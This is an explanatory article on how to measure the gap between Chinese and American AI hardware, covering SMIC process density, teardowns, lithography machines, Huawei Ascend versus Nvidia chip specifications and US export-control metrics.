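# How to measure how far one country lags another in AI hardware

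## What "behind in AI hardware" can mean, and how to choose the question

AI hardware is the chips, memory, networks and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. The central part is the AI chip, a processor built for that work. In October 2022 the United States banned the export of its more powerful AI chips to China, and officials and forecasters have since tried to estimate how far Chinese hardware lags. Most compare Nvidia, the American designer whose chips dominate the world market, with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

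The size of the gap depends on what the analyst measured, even within a single year and a single study. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises a longer report by the writers' research group, Epoch AI. For 2026, the report finds that Nvidia leads by about 2 times in transistor density (how finely a factory can print circuits), about 7 times in the calculations per second of the best chips, on paper, and about 25 times in the total computing power produced over the year. These figures are compatible because they describe different stages of making and selling chips.

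### From wafer to data centre

An AI chip begins on a wafer, a disc of silicon about 30 centimetres wide. A factory that makes chips to other companies' designs is called a foundry. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips, and SMIC is the leading foundry in China. In a step called lithography, the foundry uses light and a patterned mask to print transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. Each generation of manufacturing technology, or process node, has a name such as "7 nm". These names no longer refer to a physical dimension, so engineers compare nodes by transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print finer patterns than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones, but Chinese chipmakers cannot buy them. A foundry with only DUV machines can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several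 times, but this is slower and more expensive.

The manufacturer then cuts the wafer into dies, single pieces of silicon that can measure at most about 850 mm² each. The share of dies that work, called the yield, falls steeply with die size because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of the 137 mm² dies for a Huawei phone chip work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. Yield is probably why Huawei built its 2026 AI chip, the Ascend 950, from two dies of about 400 mm², while the 2025 Ascend 910C had two of about 665 mm².

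A die also needs memory to supply it with data. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies and sits beside the processor. A packaging plant mounts the HBM stacks and the processor dies on a shared base, the interposer, which has thousands of short wires that carry data between them. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. The finished package is the chip that customers buy, but people in the industry also call a bare die a "chip", so two counts of "chips" can differ severalfold. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because of a shortage of HBM. Even at two dies per chip, 1.5 million dies would be enough for 750,000 chips.

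Manufacturers rate a chip by its peak number of operations per second. That rating means little without the precision, the number of bits in each number the chip handles (16 for FP16, 8 for FP8 and 4 for FP4). Fewer bits allow more operations. The Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at FP8 and 2,000 trillion at FP4. US export rules account for precision by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the rate in trillions by the number of bits. The Ascend 950 has a TPP of 8,000 at either precision (1,000 × 8 or 2,000 × 4). Analysts who add up many kinds of chip often convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the rated output of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. The Ascend 950 is about half an H100e. The other important rating is memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the memory and the processor. It often limits how fast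 a model writes its answer, because the chip must repeatedly read the model from memory.

Operators join chips with fast links inside servers and racks. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 chips across 16 racks to compensate for weaker individual chips. A data centre contains many racks. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put the computing capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Every data centre delivers less than the sum of its chips' ratings because chips sit idle until data arrives, software uses them poorly, and parts fail. The capacity left for AI work is called effective compute. Epoch AI judges that Huawei's systems lose more capacity than Nvidia's because Huawei's software is far less mature.

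### Four objects of measurement

Nearly every published comparison concerns one of four things: manufacturing ability, the best product, yearly production, or the computing power available to users.

Manufacturing ability covers the density a country's factories can print, the yield they get and the number of wafers they can process. Any one of these figures is a poor stand-in for the rest. Yield, for example, doesn't show how many wafers a foundry starts, how fast each finished chip is, or whether there is memory for it. Yet Lee (2026), in *How Far Behind Is China in the AI Race?*, thought that the Ascend 910C's 40% yield, against 90% or more on Nvidia's chips, captured almost the whole hardware gap by itself. The 910C is also an awkward chip for judging Chinese factories, because many of its dies reportedly came from TSMC.

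Manufacturing ability can differ from the best product, the strongest chip that each side sells, because a company can sell a better chip than its own country could make. Huawei's plans for 2026 seem to show this. The Ascend 950 would have a lower TPP than the older 910C, which McGuire took as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make chips of the kind that TSMC had made. In 2025, an analyst who looked only at products would have underestimated how far Chinese manufacturing lagged. The gap also depends on whether the products compared are single chips, where Huawei is weakest, or large linked systems, where it is arguably most competitive.

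Yearly production is the performance of each kind of chip multiplied by the number made that year, added up across all kinds. McGuire calls this total the best single metric of a country's ability to produce AI hardware, with good reason. Huawei's stated strategy is to make inferior chips in large enough numbers to compete, and density figures and specification sheets can't show whether that is working. On Epoch AI's estimate, it is not working in 2026. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much weaker, so its total production is well under a quarter of Nvidia's.

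McGuire's metric still leaves out computing power that a country obtains from abroad. The computing power available to users includes imported, smuggled and rented chips as well as domestic ones, so it can change even when domestic production does not. McGuire estimates that sales of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on later Epoch AI data, puts the United States' share of the AI computing power acquired worldwide since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%. That gap of roughly seven to one is far smaller than the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's production. China's share by number of chips is higher, at about 18%, because Chinese users rely more on less powerful chips.

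Production is a flow, measured per year, while installed computing power is a stock that builds up over time. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) found that the world's stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of the stock at any moment is less than a year old. A one-off stockpile therefore makes up a shrinking share of the world total, and a country that loses access to new chips soon falls behind in stock as well as in flow. Growth in the flow has slowed recently. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

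Some widely quoted figures don't fit any of the four. *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) reports the Chinese academician Wu Hequan's view that China has 21% of "global computing capacity" and the United States 46%. That would make the gap only about two to one, but the figures may cover more than AI chips. Market share can also mislead. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (ABC News, 2026) describes Huawei overtaking Nvidia inside China, but export controls that keep Nvidia's best chips out of the country could cause that even if Huawei's chips didn't improve.

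### Ratios and years

An analyst can state any of these gaps as a ratio or as a number of years. The ratio is the leader's figure divided by the follower's at the same date. The lag in years is the time since the leader reached the follower's current figure.

A lag in years and a performance ratio can point in different directions. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, but it also expects the performance ratio between the two companies' best chips to grow from about 7 in 2026 to about 17.5 in 2027. Both can be true if Nvidia is improving faster than it did some years ago, because the same lag in years then means a larger gap in performance. Either measure alone would therefore be misleading. A lag in years also assumes that the leader once had hardware comparable to the follower's. That is doubtful for a system such as Huawei's CloudMatrix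 384, because Nvidia has built its systems with fewer, stronger chips.

### Which country, and whose chips

"China" and "the United States" are also ambiguous, because a chip's designer, place of manufacture, owner and user may belong to four different countries. Suppose a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips from the American operator of a data centre in Malaysia. That computing power is Malaysian by location, American by ownership and design, Taiwanese by manufacture, and Chinese by use. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, describes how the host country, the operator's home country and the users' country can all claim jurisdiction over the same facility.

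US export rules now rely on most of these meanings at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, goes by where the buyer is headquartered. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that exporters need a licence to supply a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. This left a gap for renting, and McGuire wrote in December 2025 that Chinese companies could still rent American chips through the cloud. In November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule against using data centres in third countries to get round the controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, exporters now need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre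 will use them to provide companies headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP in total, the rated output of about 760 H100s. The same rule requires a foundry to consider the location and parentage of a chip's designer when deciding whether it may fill an order.

The definition of the gap can change its measured size more than better data can. Epoch AI finds a 25-fold gap between Nvidia and Huawei in 2026 output when it credits Huawei with every Ascend chip the company can assemble, including those with HBM that it stockpiled from South Korea's Samsung or obtained through smuggling. Counting only chips with Chinese-made HBM widens the gap to nearly 200-fold. This stricter count is harsh because it also excludes some 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory that Chinese suppliers may well have made. The result also depends on whom Huawei is compared with. Feith, on the Hudson Institute's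 website, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026, whereas Epoch AI puts Huawei at just under 4% of Nvidia alone. Part of the difference is that the estimate Feith cites is based on fewer Huawei chips.

The leader is a supply chain that runs through several countries. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States. TSMC makes the dies in Taiwan, where, 何 reports, plants package nearly all advanced AI chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea supply HBM, as does the American company Micron. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of EUV machines. If AI chips were counted by where they are packaged, the United States would produce almost none. For export controls it makes sense to treat the whole chain as the leader, because American and allied rules shut China out of it at several points: the machines, the memory, the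 foundries and the finished chips. But this grouping would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the United States could make if shipments from Taiwan stopped.

### Matching the measure to the decision

An estimate of the gap is useful to the extent that it measures what a decision would change. A government deciding whether to allow sales of a particular chip needs to know how good the buyers' alternatives are and how many they could get. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way to sales of the H200 to China, limits both the performance and the number of chips sold. The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped of that product to customers in the United States, and the exporter must certify that the sales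 will not delay American orders. A limit on chipmaking machines affects factories first and chip output only after some time.

| Decision | What to measure | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| License a chip for sale to China | Best product available without the sale, and the yearly production that the sale would add to | Chinese designers, plus imports already allowed |
| Restrict chipmaking machines | Manufacturing ability: density, yield, wafers processed | Factories in China |
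| Restrict memory | Yearly production, split by the source of the HBM | Chinese designers |
| Restrict remote access | Computing power available to users | Companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips are |
| Forecast the training of AI models | Effective compute that one project can use | The largest developers in each country |

Forecasts of model training need the narrowest measure, the computing power available to a single project, because no developer controls all of a country's chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a commentary on a forecasting scenario, argues that success in AI depends on this concentrated computing power. It estimates that Google, probably the best supplied American company, has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China has 15% of the total and puts two-thirds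 of that into one national project, which leaves it only three to six months behind in AI despite a fivefold disadvantage in hardware. It is uncertain whether a government could pool chips on that scale, and chips in scattered data centres are hard to use for one training run. If it did, the gap between the leading projects would shrink even though national totals stayed the same.

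## Dating the manufacturing process

A government that restricts sales of chipmaking machines needs to know what the other country's factories can make. Analysts usually look for the year in which TSMC could do what SMIC can do now. They identify SMIC's newest process in a chip that is on sale, measure the chip, find the TSMC process with the same measurements, and subtract the dates.

To date an SMIC process, analysts need a chip they can cut open, because SMIC only numbers its processes (N+1, N+2, N+3) and publishes no roadmap that translates the numbers into nanometres. The chip is usually a phone processor, since Huawei used SMIC's newest process in its Kirin phone processors before its AI chips, and small dies are easier to make. *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, by TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart and sells its findings, describes disagreement over the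 Kirin 9030, which came out in Huawei's Mate 80 phones in November 2025. Observers differed on whether SMIC had made it on a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2.

### Node names and transistor density

Each foundry names its own processes, and no outside body checks the names. Intel, for example, renamed the last version of its 10 nm process "Intel 7". Outsiders who classify a process must also decide which dimensions to compare. When SMIC's N+1 came to light in 2022, TechInsights put it in the 7 nm group because its circuit blocks were about as tall as those of other 7 nm processes, although its gates, fins and wires were further apart than in the best of those processes. Clarke objected in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* that the published material didn't give the pitch of an important wiring layer.

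Transistor density is a better basis for comparison. Designers build most logic circuits from standard cells, ready-made blocks that sit side by side in rows of equal height. A cell's area depends largely on the height of the row, called the cell height, and the distance between neighboring transistor gates along the row, called the gate pitch. The usual formula for calculating density from these dimensions is the Bohr metric, which the Intel engineer Mark Bohr proposed in 2017. It is a weighted average of the densities of a simple circuit, the two-input NAND gate (60%), and a complicated one, the scan flip-flop (40%).

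A NAND gate has four transistors and takes up three gate pitches, which makes 1.333 transistors per pitch. A flip-flop packs in more. The densities that Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, calculated for the research firm SemiAnalysis imply about 1.684 per pitch. The weighted average is 0.6 × 1.333 + 0.4 × 1.684 = 1.474, so:

density = 1.474 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

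SMIC's N+3 has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm, which multiply to 0.012996 µm². Dividing 1.474 by that area gives a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). TSMC's N6 has the same gate pitch and a cell height of 240 nm, so its density is 107.7 MTr/mm².

The constant 1.474 applies only to processes with the same spacing between cells. TSMC's older N7 has the same gate pitch and cell height as N6 but leaves a wider gap between cells, so it reaches only about 91 MTr/mm². An analyst who compared only gate pitch and cell height would treat N6 and N7 as the same process.

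### What a teardown measures

Ahmad and Wagner took apart a Kirin 9030 Pro and, for comparison, MediaTek's Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6. They photographed each die to find its processor cores and memory, then cut thin slices through chosen spots and viewed them in an electron microscope. Slices in one direction show the cell height and half of the wiring layers, and slices at right angles to them show the gate pitch and the other layers.

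The results depend on a handful of cuts through features a few nanometres wide, and Ahmad and Wagner call their absolute figures for the transistor fins approximate. They measured one N6 wiring layer at about 43 nm instead of the expected 40 nm, probably because the wires there were sparse. One cut aimed at the graphics processor landed in the memory beside it, and they could not interpret the rows of transistors until X-ray analysis identified the location.

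A teardown also shows only what one product used, and the process may allow more. TSMC offers N6 customers a set of dense cells and a set of faster, larger ones, and the designer's choice between them changes the density an analyst measures. Ahmad and Wagner found only one set of cells in the Kirin 9030. From the slices, they could tell whether a foundry had patterned a layer twice or four times, but not whether it had used DUV or EUV light.

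### SMIC's N+3 in the Kirin 9030

The wires of the lowest wiring layer in the Kirin 9030 repeat every 32.5 nm. In Panther Lake, the first PC processor that Intel sells on its new 18A process, the same layer repeats every 36 nm. This difference is a poor guide to how the two processes compare, though several headlines and videos took it as a sign that SMIC had beaten Intel. The lowest layer only joins transistors within a cell. Intel also moved the power wires to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front, and built Panther Lake largely from the faster, larger cells. 18A allows a spacing of 32 nm. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that SMIC's N+3 is 38% less dense than the densest version of 18A, which implies about 180 MTr/mm² for that version.

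SMIC's N+3 process has a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter (MTr/mm²), 5% above TSMC's N6. That is about half the 224 MTr/mm² that Epoch AI gives for N3P, the TSMC process in Nvidia's Rubin chips. Ahmad and Wagner treat 138 MTr/mm² as level with TSMC's N5, so SMIC would need about 22% more density to match N5.

SemiAnalysis and TechInsights agree on most points about SMIC's N+3 process. Ahmad and Wagner describe it as a third-generation 7 nm process with the density of N6 and conclude that China is advancing without closing the gap to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology that is "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described the performance of N+3 as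 approaching 5 nm class. The two statements are compatible because the first is about dimensions and the second is about performance, but someone who saw only the second could easily date the process to the wrong TSMC node.

### From a match to a number of years

The measured lag depends on which events the analyst compares. TSMC announced N6 in April 2019 and began volume production near the end of 2020, and the first phones with N6 chips went on sale in March 2021. The Kirin 9030 came out in November 2025, which was 6.6, about 5 and 4.7 years after these events, respectively.

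The comparison should use the same event for both companies. SMIC didn't announce N+3, and outsiders don't know when volume production began, so the first product is the only event available for both. The choice of product also matters. TechInsights found N+1 in a Bitcoin-mining chip, a simple design that tolerates uneven manufacturing, whereas Huawei's phones returned to domestically made processors only in late 2023, on N+2. Counting the mining chip instead of the phone would make SMIC look more than a year faster.

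The label attached to N+3 matters even more:

| Label given to N+3 | TSMC process with that label | First phones on sale | Lag when the Kirin 9030 came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7 nm" | N7 | September 2018 | 7.2 years |
| "6 nm" | N6 | March 2021 | 4.7 years |
| "5 nm" | N5 | October 2020 | 5.1 years |

Labeling N+3 "5 nm" makes it sound more advanced than "6 nm" but produces a longer lag, because TSMC introduced N6 after N5, as an inexpensive upgrade for customers still using N7. Dating N+3 by N6 therefore understates how long ago TSMC had chips of that density.

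The date when the leader first reached the follower's density is a better measure of the lag than process labels. TSMC's N7+ process, whose only customer was Huawei, reached the market in phones in autumn 2019. TSMC rated it 15% to 20% denser than N7, or 105 to 109 MTr/mm², slightly less dense than N+3. N5, which is much denser than N+3, arrived in October 2020, and Huawei's Kirin 9000 phone chip was among the first made on it. SMIC was therefore five to six years behind when the Kirin 9030 came out.

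TechInsights' newsletter *The Chip Insider* estimates that SMIC was four years behind in 2023 and six years behind in mid-2026. By the method above, the lag grew less. N+2 had a gate pitch of about 63 nm and a cell height of 252 nm, which gives a density of at most 93 MTr/mm², close to that of N7. The first phone on N+2 came out about five years after the first on N7, so the lag at release grew from about five years for N+2 to between five and six for N+3. The rest of the difference may come from the date at which the lag is measured. A lag grows by a year every year until the follower sells something better, so by mid-2026 the lag of five to six years had become nearly six to nearly seven. An estimate should therefore state whether it refers to the day the chip came out or to the present.

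### What equal density leaves out

N+3 and N6 have nearly equal density, but N+3 takes more steps to make. An immersion DUV machine, the most advanced kind of DUV machine, can print lines about 80 nm apart in one exposure. To get closer lines, the foundry coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then removes the line itself, leaving two lines in place of one. This halves the spacing to about 40 nm, and repeating it allows spacings down to about 20 nm. N+3's lowest wiring layer has a spacing of 32.5 nm, so it needs both rounds. The same layer in N6 has a spacing of about 40 nm and needs only one, and TSMC can also use EUV machines for the most difficult layers. Each added round requires more masks and more time on each wafer, and creates more chances for misalignment. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 matches N6 in density but not in cost or maturity. They expect SMIC's next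 process to need two rounds on more layers.

The gap is wider in power efficiency than in density. Apple's current low-power phone core does 20% more integer work than the Kirin 9030's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per watt. Some of that advantage comes from Apple's design and some from the newer TSMC process, and this comparison doesn't separate the two. The Kirin 9030 Pro performs about as well as the best Android phones from three years earlier, so dating the chip by speed makes Huawei's designers look closer to the leaders than SMIC is.

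A teardown can't measure yield, the share of dies that work, because only working chips are sold. Yield matters more for AI chips because their dies are larger. On the same process, the Kirin 9030 phone chip measures about 140 mm², while each die of the Ascend 950 AI chip measures about 400 mm². A working phone chip proves that SMIC can print circuits of this density, but it doesn't show the cost of making large dies in quantity.

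Comparing AI chips only with other AI chips can also change the measured lag, because Nvidia moved to new processes later than phone makers did. It used N7 for the A100 in 2020 and a process from the N5 family for the H100 in 2022. The Ascend 950, with a density between those of the two processes, entered mass production in early 2026. By this measure, SMIC and Huawei were roughly three and a half to six years behind.

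### The lag in lithography machines

Claims that China is ten or more years behind in chipmaking are often based on its chipmaking machines. TrendForce's *U.S. EUV Export Ban Causes China's Chip-Making to Lag* (2024) reports that Christophe Fouquet, the chief executive of ASML, told the Dutch newspaper NRC in December 2024 that the ban on EUV exports would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. Fouquet was predicting the ban's effect, but Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind* presented his remark as a description of SMIC and Huawei at the time, which the density of SMIC's N+3 process doesn't support.

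Chinese engineers completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, according to Asia Times, which draws on a Reuters investigation. The machine generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip at the time of the report. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*, the engineers have struggled most to replicate the precision optics that the German company Carl Zeiss makes for ASML.

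The light source is another difficulty. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that a prototype from the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex is three to five years from mass production. ASML's commercial machines use sources of several hundred watts. A weaker source exposes fewer wafers per hour because each spot on a wafer needs a certain dose of light. In October 2026, Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, still judged China to be far behind ASML despite the publicity around such advances.

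The choice of event changes this lag too. ASML sent its first experimental EUV machines to research institutes in 2006, so the Chinese prototype came 19 years later. The first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, so if the Chinese project meets its timetable and equivalent products appear in 2030, they would be 11 years behind. Analysts at the bank UBS doubt that China will have a viable EUV alternative within a decade, and they think Chinese lithography is roughly where ASML was in 2004 (The Next Web, *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*).

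China can lag by ten years or more in chipmaking tools but only five or six in chips because SMIC doesn't depend on Chinese machines. It makes N+3 chips on immersion DUV machines from ASML. The chip lag reflects the best equipment China can buy and the extra cost its foundries will bear. The tool lag reflects what China could build alone, and it would matter more than the chip lag if ASML stopped supplying or servicing the DUV machines.

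For that case, the older technology, immersion DUV, matters more than EUV. Li (2026) reported in July 2026, in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, that China had begun producing immersion DUV machines of its own design, and UBS expects high-volume manufacturing in two to five years. The leading Chinese machine still relies on Zeiss lenses of a kind sold only to ASML, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. Stanciuc also reports that Huawei is funding the toolmakers and pressing SMIC to use their machines. Chinese-made DUV machines would not make SMIC's transistors denser, because it already has machines of that type, but they would let it build factories that export controls could not easily stop.

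### Stacked dies and "equivalent density"

Huawei is also trying to raise density without better lithography, using a technique it calls LogicFolding. It bonds two dies face to face with very fine copper connections, so that parts of the same circuit sit on top of each other. TechNode (2026) reported the launch of the first such chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in September 2026. Huawei gives it an "equivalent" density of 238 MTr/mm², up from 155 for the Kirin 9030 Pro. For two reasons, this does not put SMIC ahead of TSMC's N3P, even though 238 is higher than N3P's single-layer density.

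Huawei calculates transistor density by dividing the number of transistors in both dies by the area of one. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news report on photographs of the silicon, gives each die an area of 120.65 mm². At 238 MTr/mm² of footprint, the chip would have about 28.7 billion transistors. The two dies have a combined area of 241 mm², so the density per mm² of silicon would be 119 MTr/mm².

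Huawei's density figures also differ from the Bohr metric. Huawei gives 155 MTr/mm² for the Kirin 9030 Pro, a single-layer chip whose process Ahmad and Wagner put at 113.4. Huawei may be counting memory, which packs transistors more tightly than logic. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+3's densest six-transistor memory cell covers 0.026 square micrometres, equal to about 230 MTr/mm². If the same discount of about 27% applies to the Kirin 9050 Pro, its density falls from 238 to about 174 MTr/mm², still counted over one footprint. Ahmad and Wagner reduce Huawei's 2030 target from 292 to 215, which is nearly the same discount.

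An analyst who accepts transistor densities for stacked dies must use them for both sides. Ahmad and Wagner did this for AMD's MI450X, an AI chip with a TSMC N2 die on top of an N3P die, and got 460 MTr/mm² for 2026. By their count, Huawei's target for 2031 is only 295 MTr/mm².

The transistors themselves are no more advanced than before. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper die uses N+3 and the lower one the older N+2, although neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. The lower die holds mostly cache memory and input/output circuits, which Downing (2026) also notes in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*. Bùi adds that each major block, such as a processor core, still spans both dies, with its cache directly beneath the circuits that use it. About 80,000 vertical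 connections pass through the lower die and take up about 8% of its usable area.

Stacking can still make a better chip, because shorter wires waste less power. Huawei reports that its fastest processor cores use 41% less power than the previous chip's at equal performance. IT之家 cites the research firm Bernstein's estimate that the Kirin 9050 Pro narrowed the gap between Huawei's phone chips and Apple's from about four years to about three. Under the dating procedure, SMIC's date hasn't changed, because the newest process used in the phone is still N+3. Both results can be right, since Bernstein compared finished chips and the procedure dates only the manufacturing process.

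The gain will be harder to repeat in AI chips, which Huawei doesn't plan to fold until 2030. Both dies in a stack must work, so if 70% of small phone dies are good, about half of the pairs will work. Epoch AI calculates that at the same defect density, about 1% of pairs of 800 mm² dies would work, before counting bonding failures. A foundry can test dies before bonding to avoid pairing good dies with bad ones, but it still has to produce enough good large dies.

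## Comparing named chips on paper

Most public claims about the gap compare one named chip with another. Nvidia and Huawei both publish specifications, so anyone can compare their figures without cutting a chip open. But for late 2026, careful analysts could find anything from no gap to a seventeenfold one.

This method compares the best chip the follower sells in volume with one of the leader's chips. The comparison starts with the speed of both chips at the same precision. It then covers memory bandwidth, memory size, link speed and price, because a chip can be level on one of these and far behind on another.

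### Choosing the two chips

Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions with the same processor dies but different memory. The 950PR has slower memory that Huawei can get more easily. It suits prefill, the stage in which a model reads a prompt, because prefill takes a lot of calculation but moves little data to and from memory. The 950DT has faster memory for training and for decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer.

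Only the 950PR was clearly being sold in volume for most of 2026. It was in mass production in the first quarter, while Huawei had scheduled the 950DT for the fourth, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026) reported an earlier date for Huawei's cloud customers, but renting out a chip in its own data centres doesn't prove that Huawei was producing it in volume. Epoch AI estimates that 950DTs make up about 320,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips of 2026. That is enough to justify using the 950DT in comparisons by the end of the year, and most analysts prefer it because its memory is closer to that of Nvidia's main chips.

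Which chip is best depends on the work. Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip, although the older Ascend 910C has a higher TPP. The 910C has no FP8 mode, so it does 8-bit work at its FP16 rate, which is about 754 trillion operations per second according to *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). The 950 does 1,000 trillion at FP8. The 910C is probably faster on 16-bit work, because a chip's rate usually halves when the number of bits doubles.

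The leader's chip should pass the same sales test on the same date. McGuire does this by comparing the best chip each company was selling in the first half of each year. For 2026, Nvidia's chip is the B300, the strongest of its Blackwell chips. Its next generation, Rubin, was due in the second half of the year, and using it instead raises the gap at FP4 from 6.75 times to roughly 17.5 times.

An analyst could instead choose the Nvidia chip built for the same job. Epoch AI notes that the 950PR closely resembles Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell, which has the same FP4 rate and memory bandwidth. That comparison is fair for a buyer who wants a prefill chip, but an analyst can't use it to judge how good a chip Nvidia can make.

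### Total processing performance

The legal definition of TPP, the measure of speed in US export rules, is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what a chip does when it runs a neural network. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers count each step as two operations, so a datasheet rate already includes it and only needs to be multiplied by the number of bits.

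The peak rate used to calculate TPP is the highest rate that the manufacturer advertises, not a measured one. If a chip supports several precisions, the one that gives the highest TPP counts. Only the rate for dense matrices counts, which excludes the higher rates that some chips reach by skipping zeros. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more need a licence for export to China. That threshold equals 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8. BIS's January 2026 rule on H200 sales refers back to this definition, and its November 2026 rule on remote access sets a limit in TPP.

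| Chip | Dense peak rate (trillion operations per second) | Bits | TPP | Relative to the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 | 1.00 |
| Ascend 910C | 754 | 16 | 12,064 | 0.76 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 0.51 |
| B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 | 3.41 |

The choice of precision makes no difference to the 950DT's TPP and almost none to the H100's, which is 15,824 at the FP16 rate of 989 trillion. The B300's FP16 rate of 2,500 trillion, however, gives a TPP of only 40,000, because Nvidia designed the chip to speed up by far more than the usual factor of four when it goes from 16 bits to 4. The B300 therefore leads the 910C by 3.3 times at FP16 but by 4.5 times in TPP. For work that needs 16 bits, the smaller figure is the better one.

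BIS also divides TPP by the area of the chip's logic dies to get its performance density. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the strictest controls if its density is 5.92 or more. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, for a density of about 9.1, and the 950 has two of about 400 mm² each, for a density of 10. The 950 has a lower TPP only because it uses less silicon, since its density is slightly higher. That doesn't rule out the trouble at SMIC that McGuire suspected.

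The B300 has two dies near the maximum size of about 850 mm², so its performance density is about 32. It has 6.75 times the performance of the 950DT because it has about 2.1 times as much silicon and gets about 3.2 times as much performance from each square millimetre. Transistor density explains little of the second factor. TSMC makes Blackwell chips on a process of the N5 family, and N5 is only about 1.2 times as dense as SMIC's N+3. The remaining factor of about 2.6 must come from other differences, which Epoch AI says include the design of the arithmetic circuits, clock speed and power. The performance gap between the chips is therefore not evidence of an equally large gap between the factories.

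### How the choice of figure changes the gap

TPP contains nothing about memory, which is why BIS added a separate limit on memory bandwidth when it opened the way to H200 sales. The other specifications show a much smaller gap than TPP does:

| | H100 | Ascend 950DT | B300 | B300 ÷ 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 rate (trillion per second) | 1,979 | 1,000 | – | – |
| FP4 rate (trillion per second) | no FP4 mode | 2,000 | 13,500 | 6.75 |
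| Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | 3,300 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 2.0 |
| Memory size (GB) | 80 or 96 | 144 | 288 | 2.0 |
| Link speed, one way (GB per second) | 450 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.9 |
| Price | $44,000 at launch | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 | 2.0 |
| FP4 rate per dollar (billion per second) | – | 100 | 338 | 3.4 |
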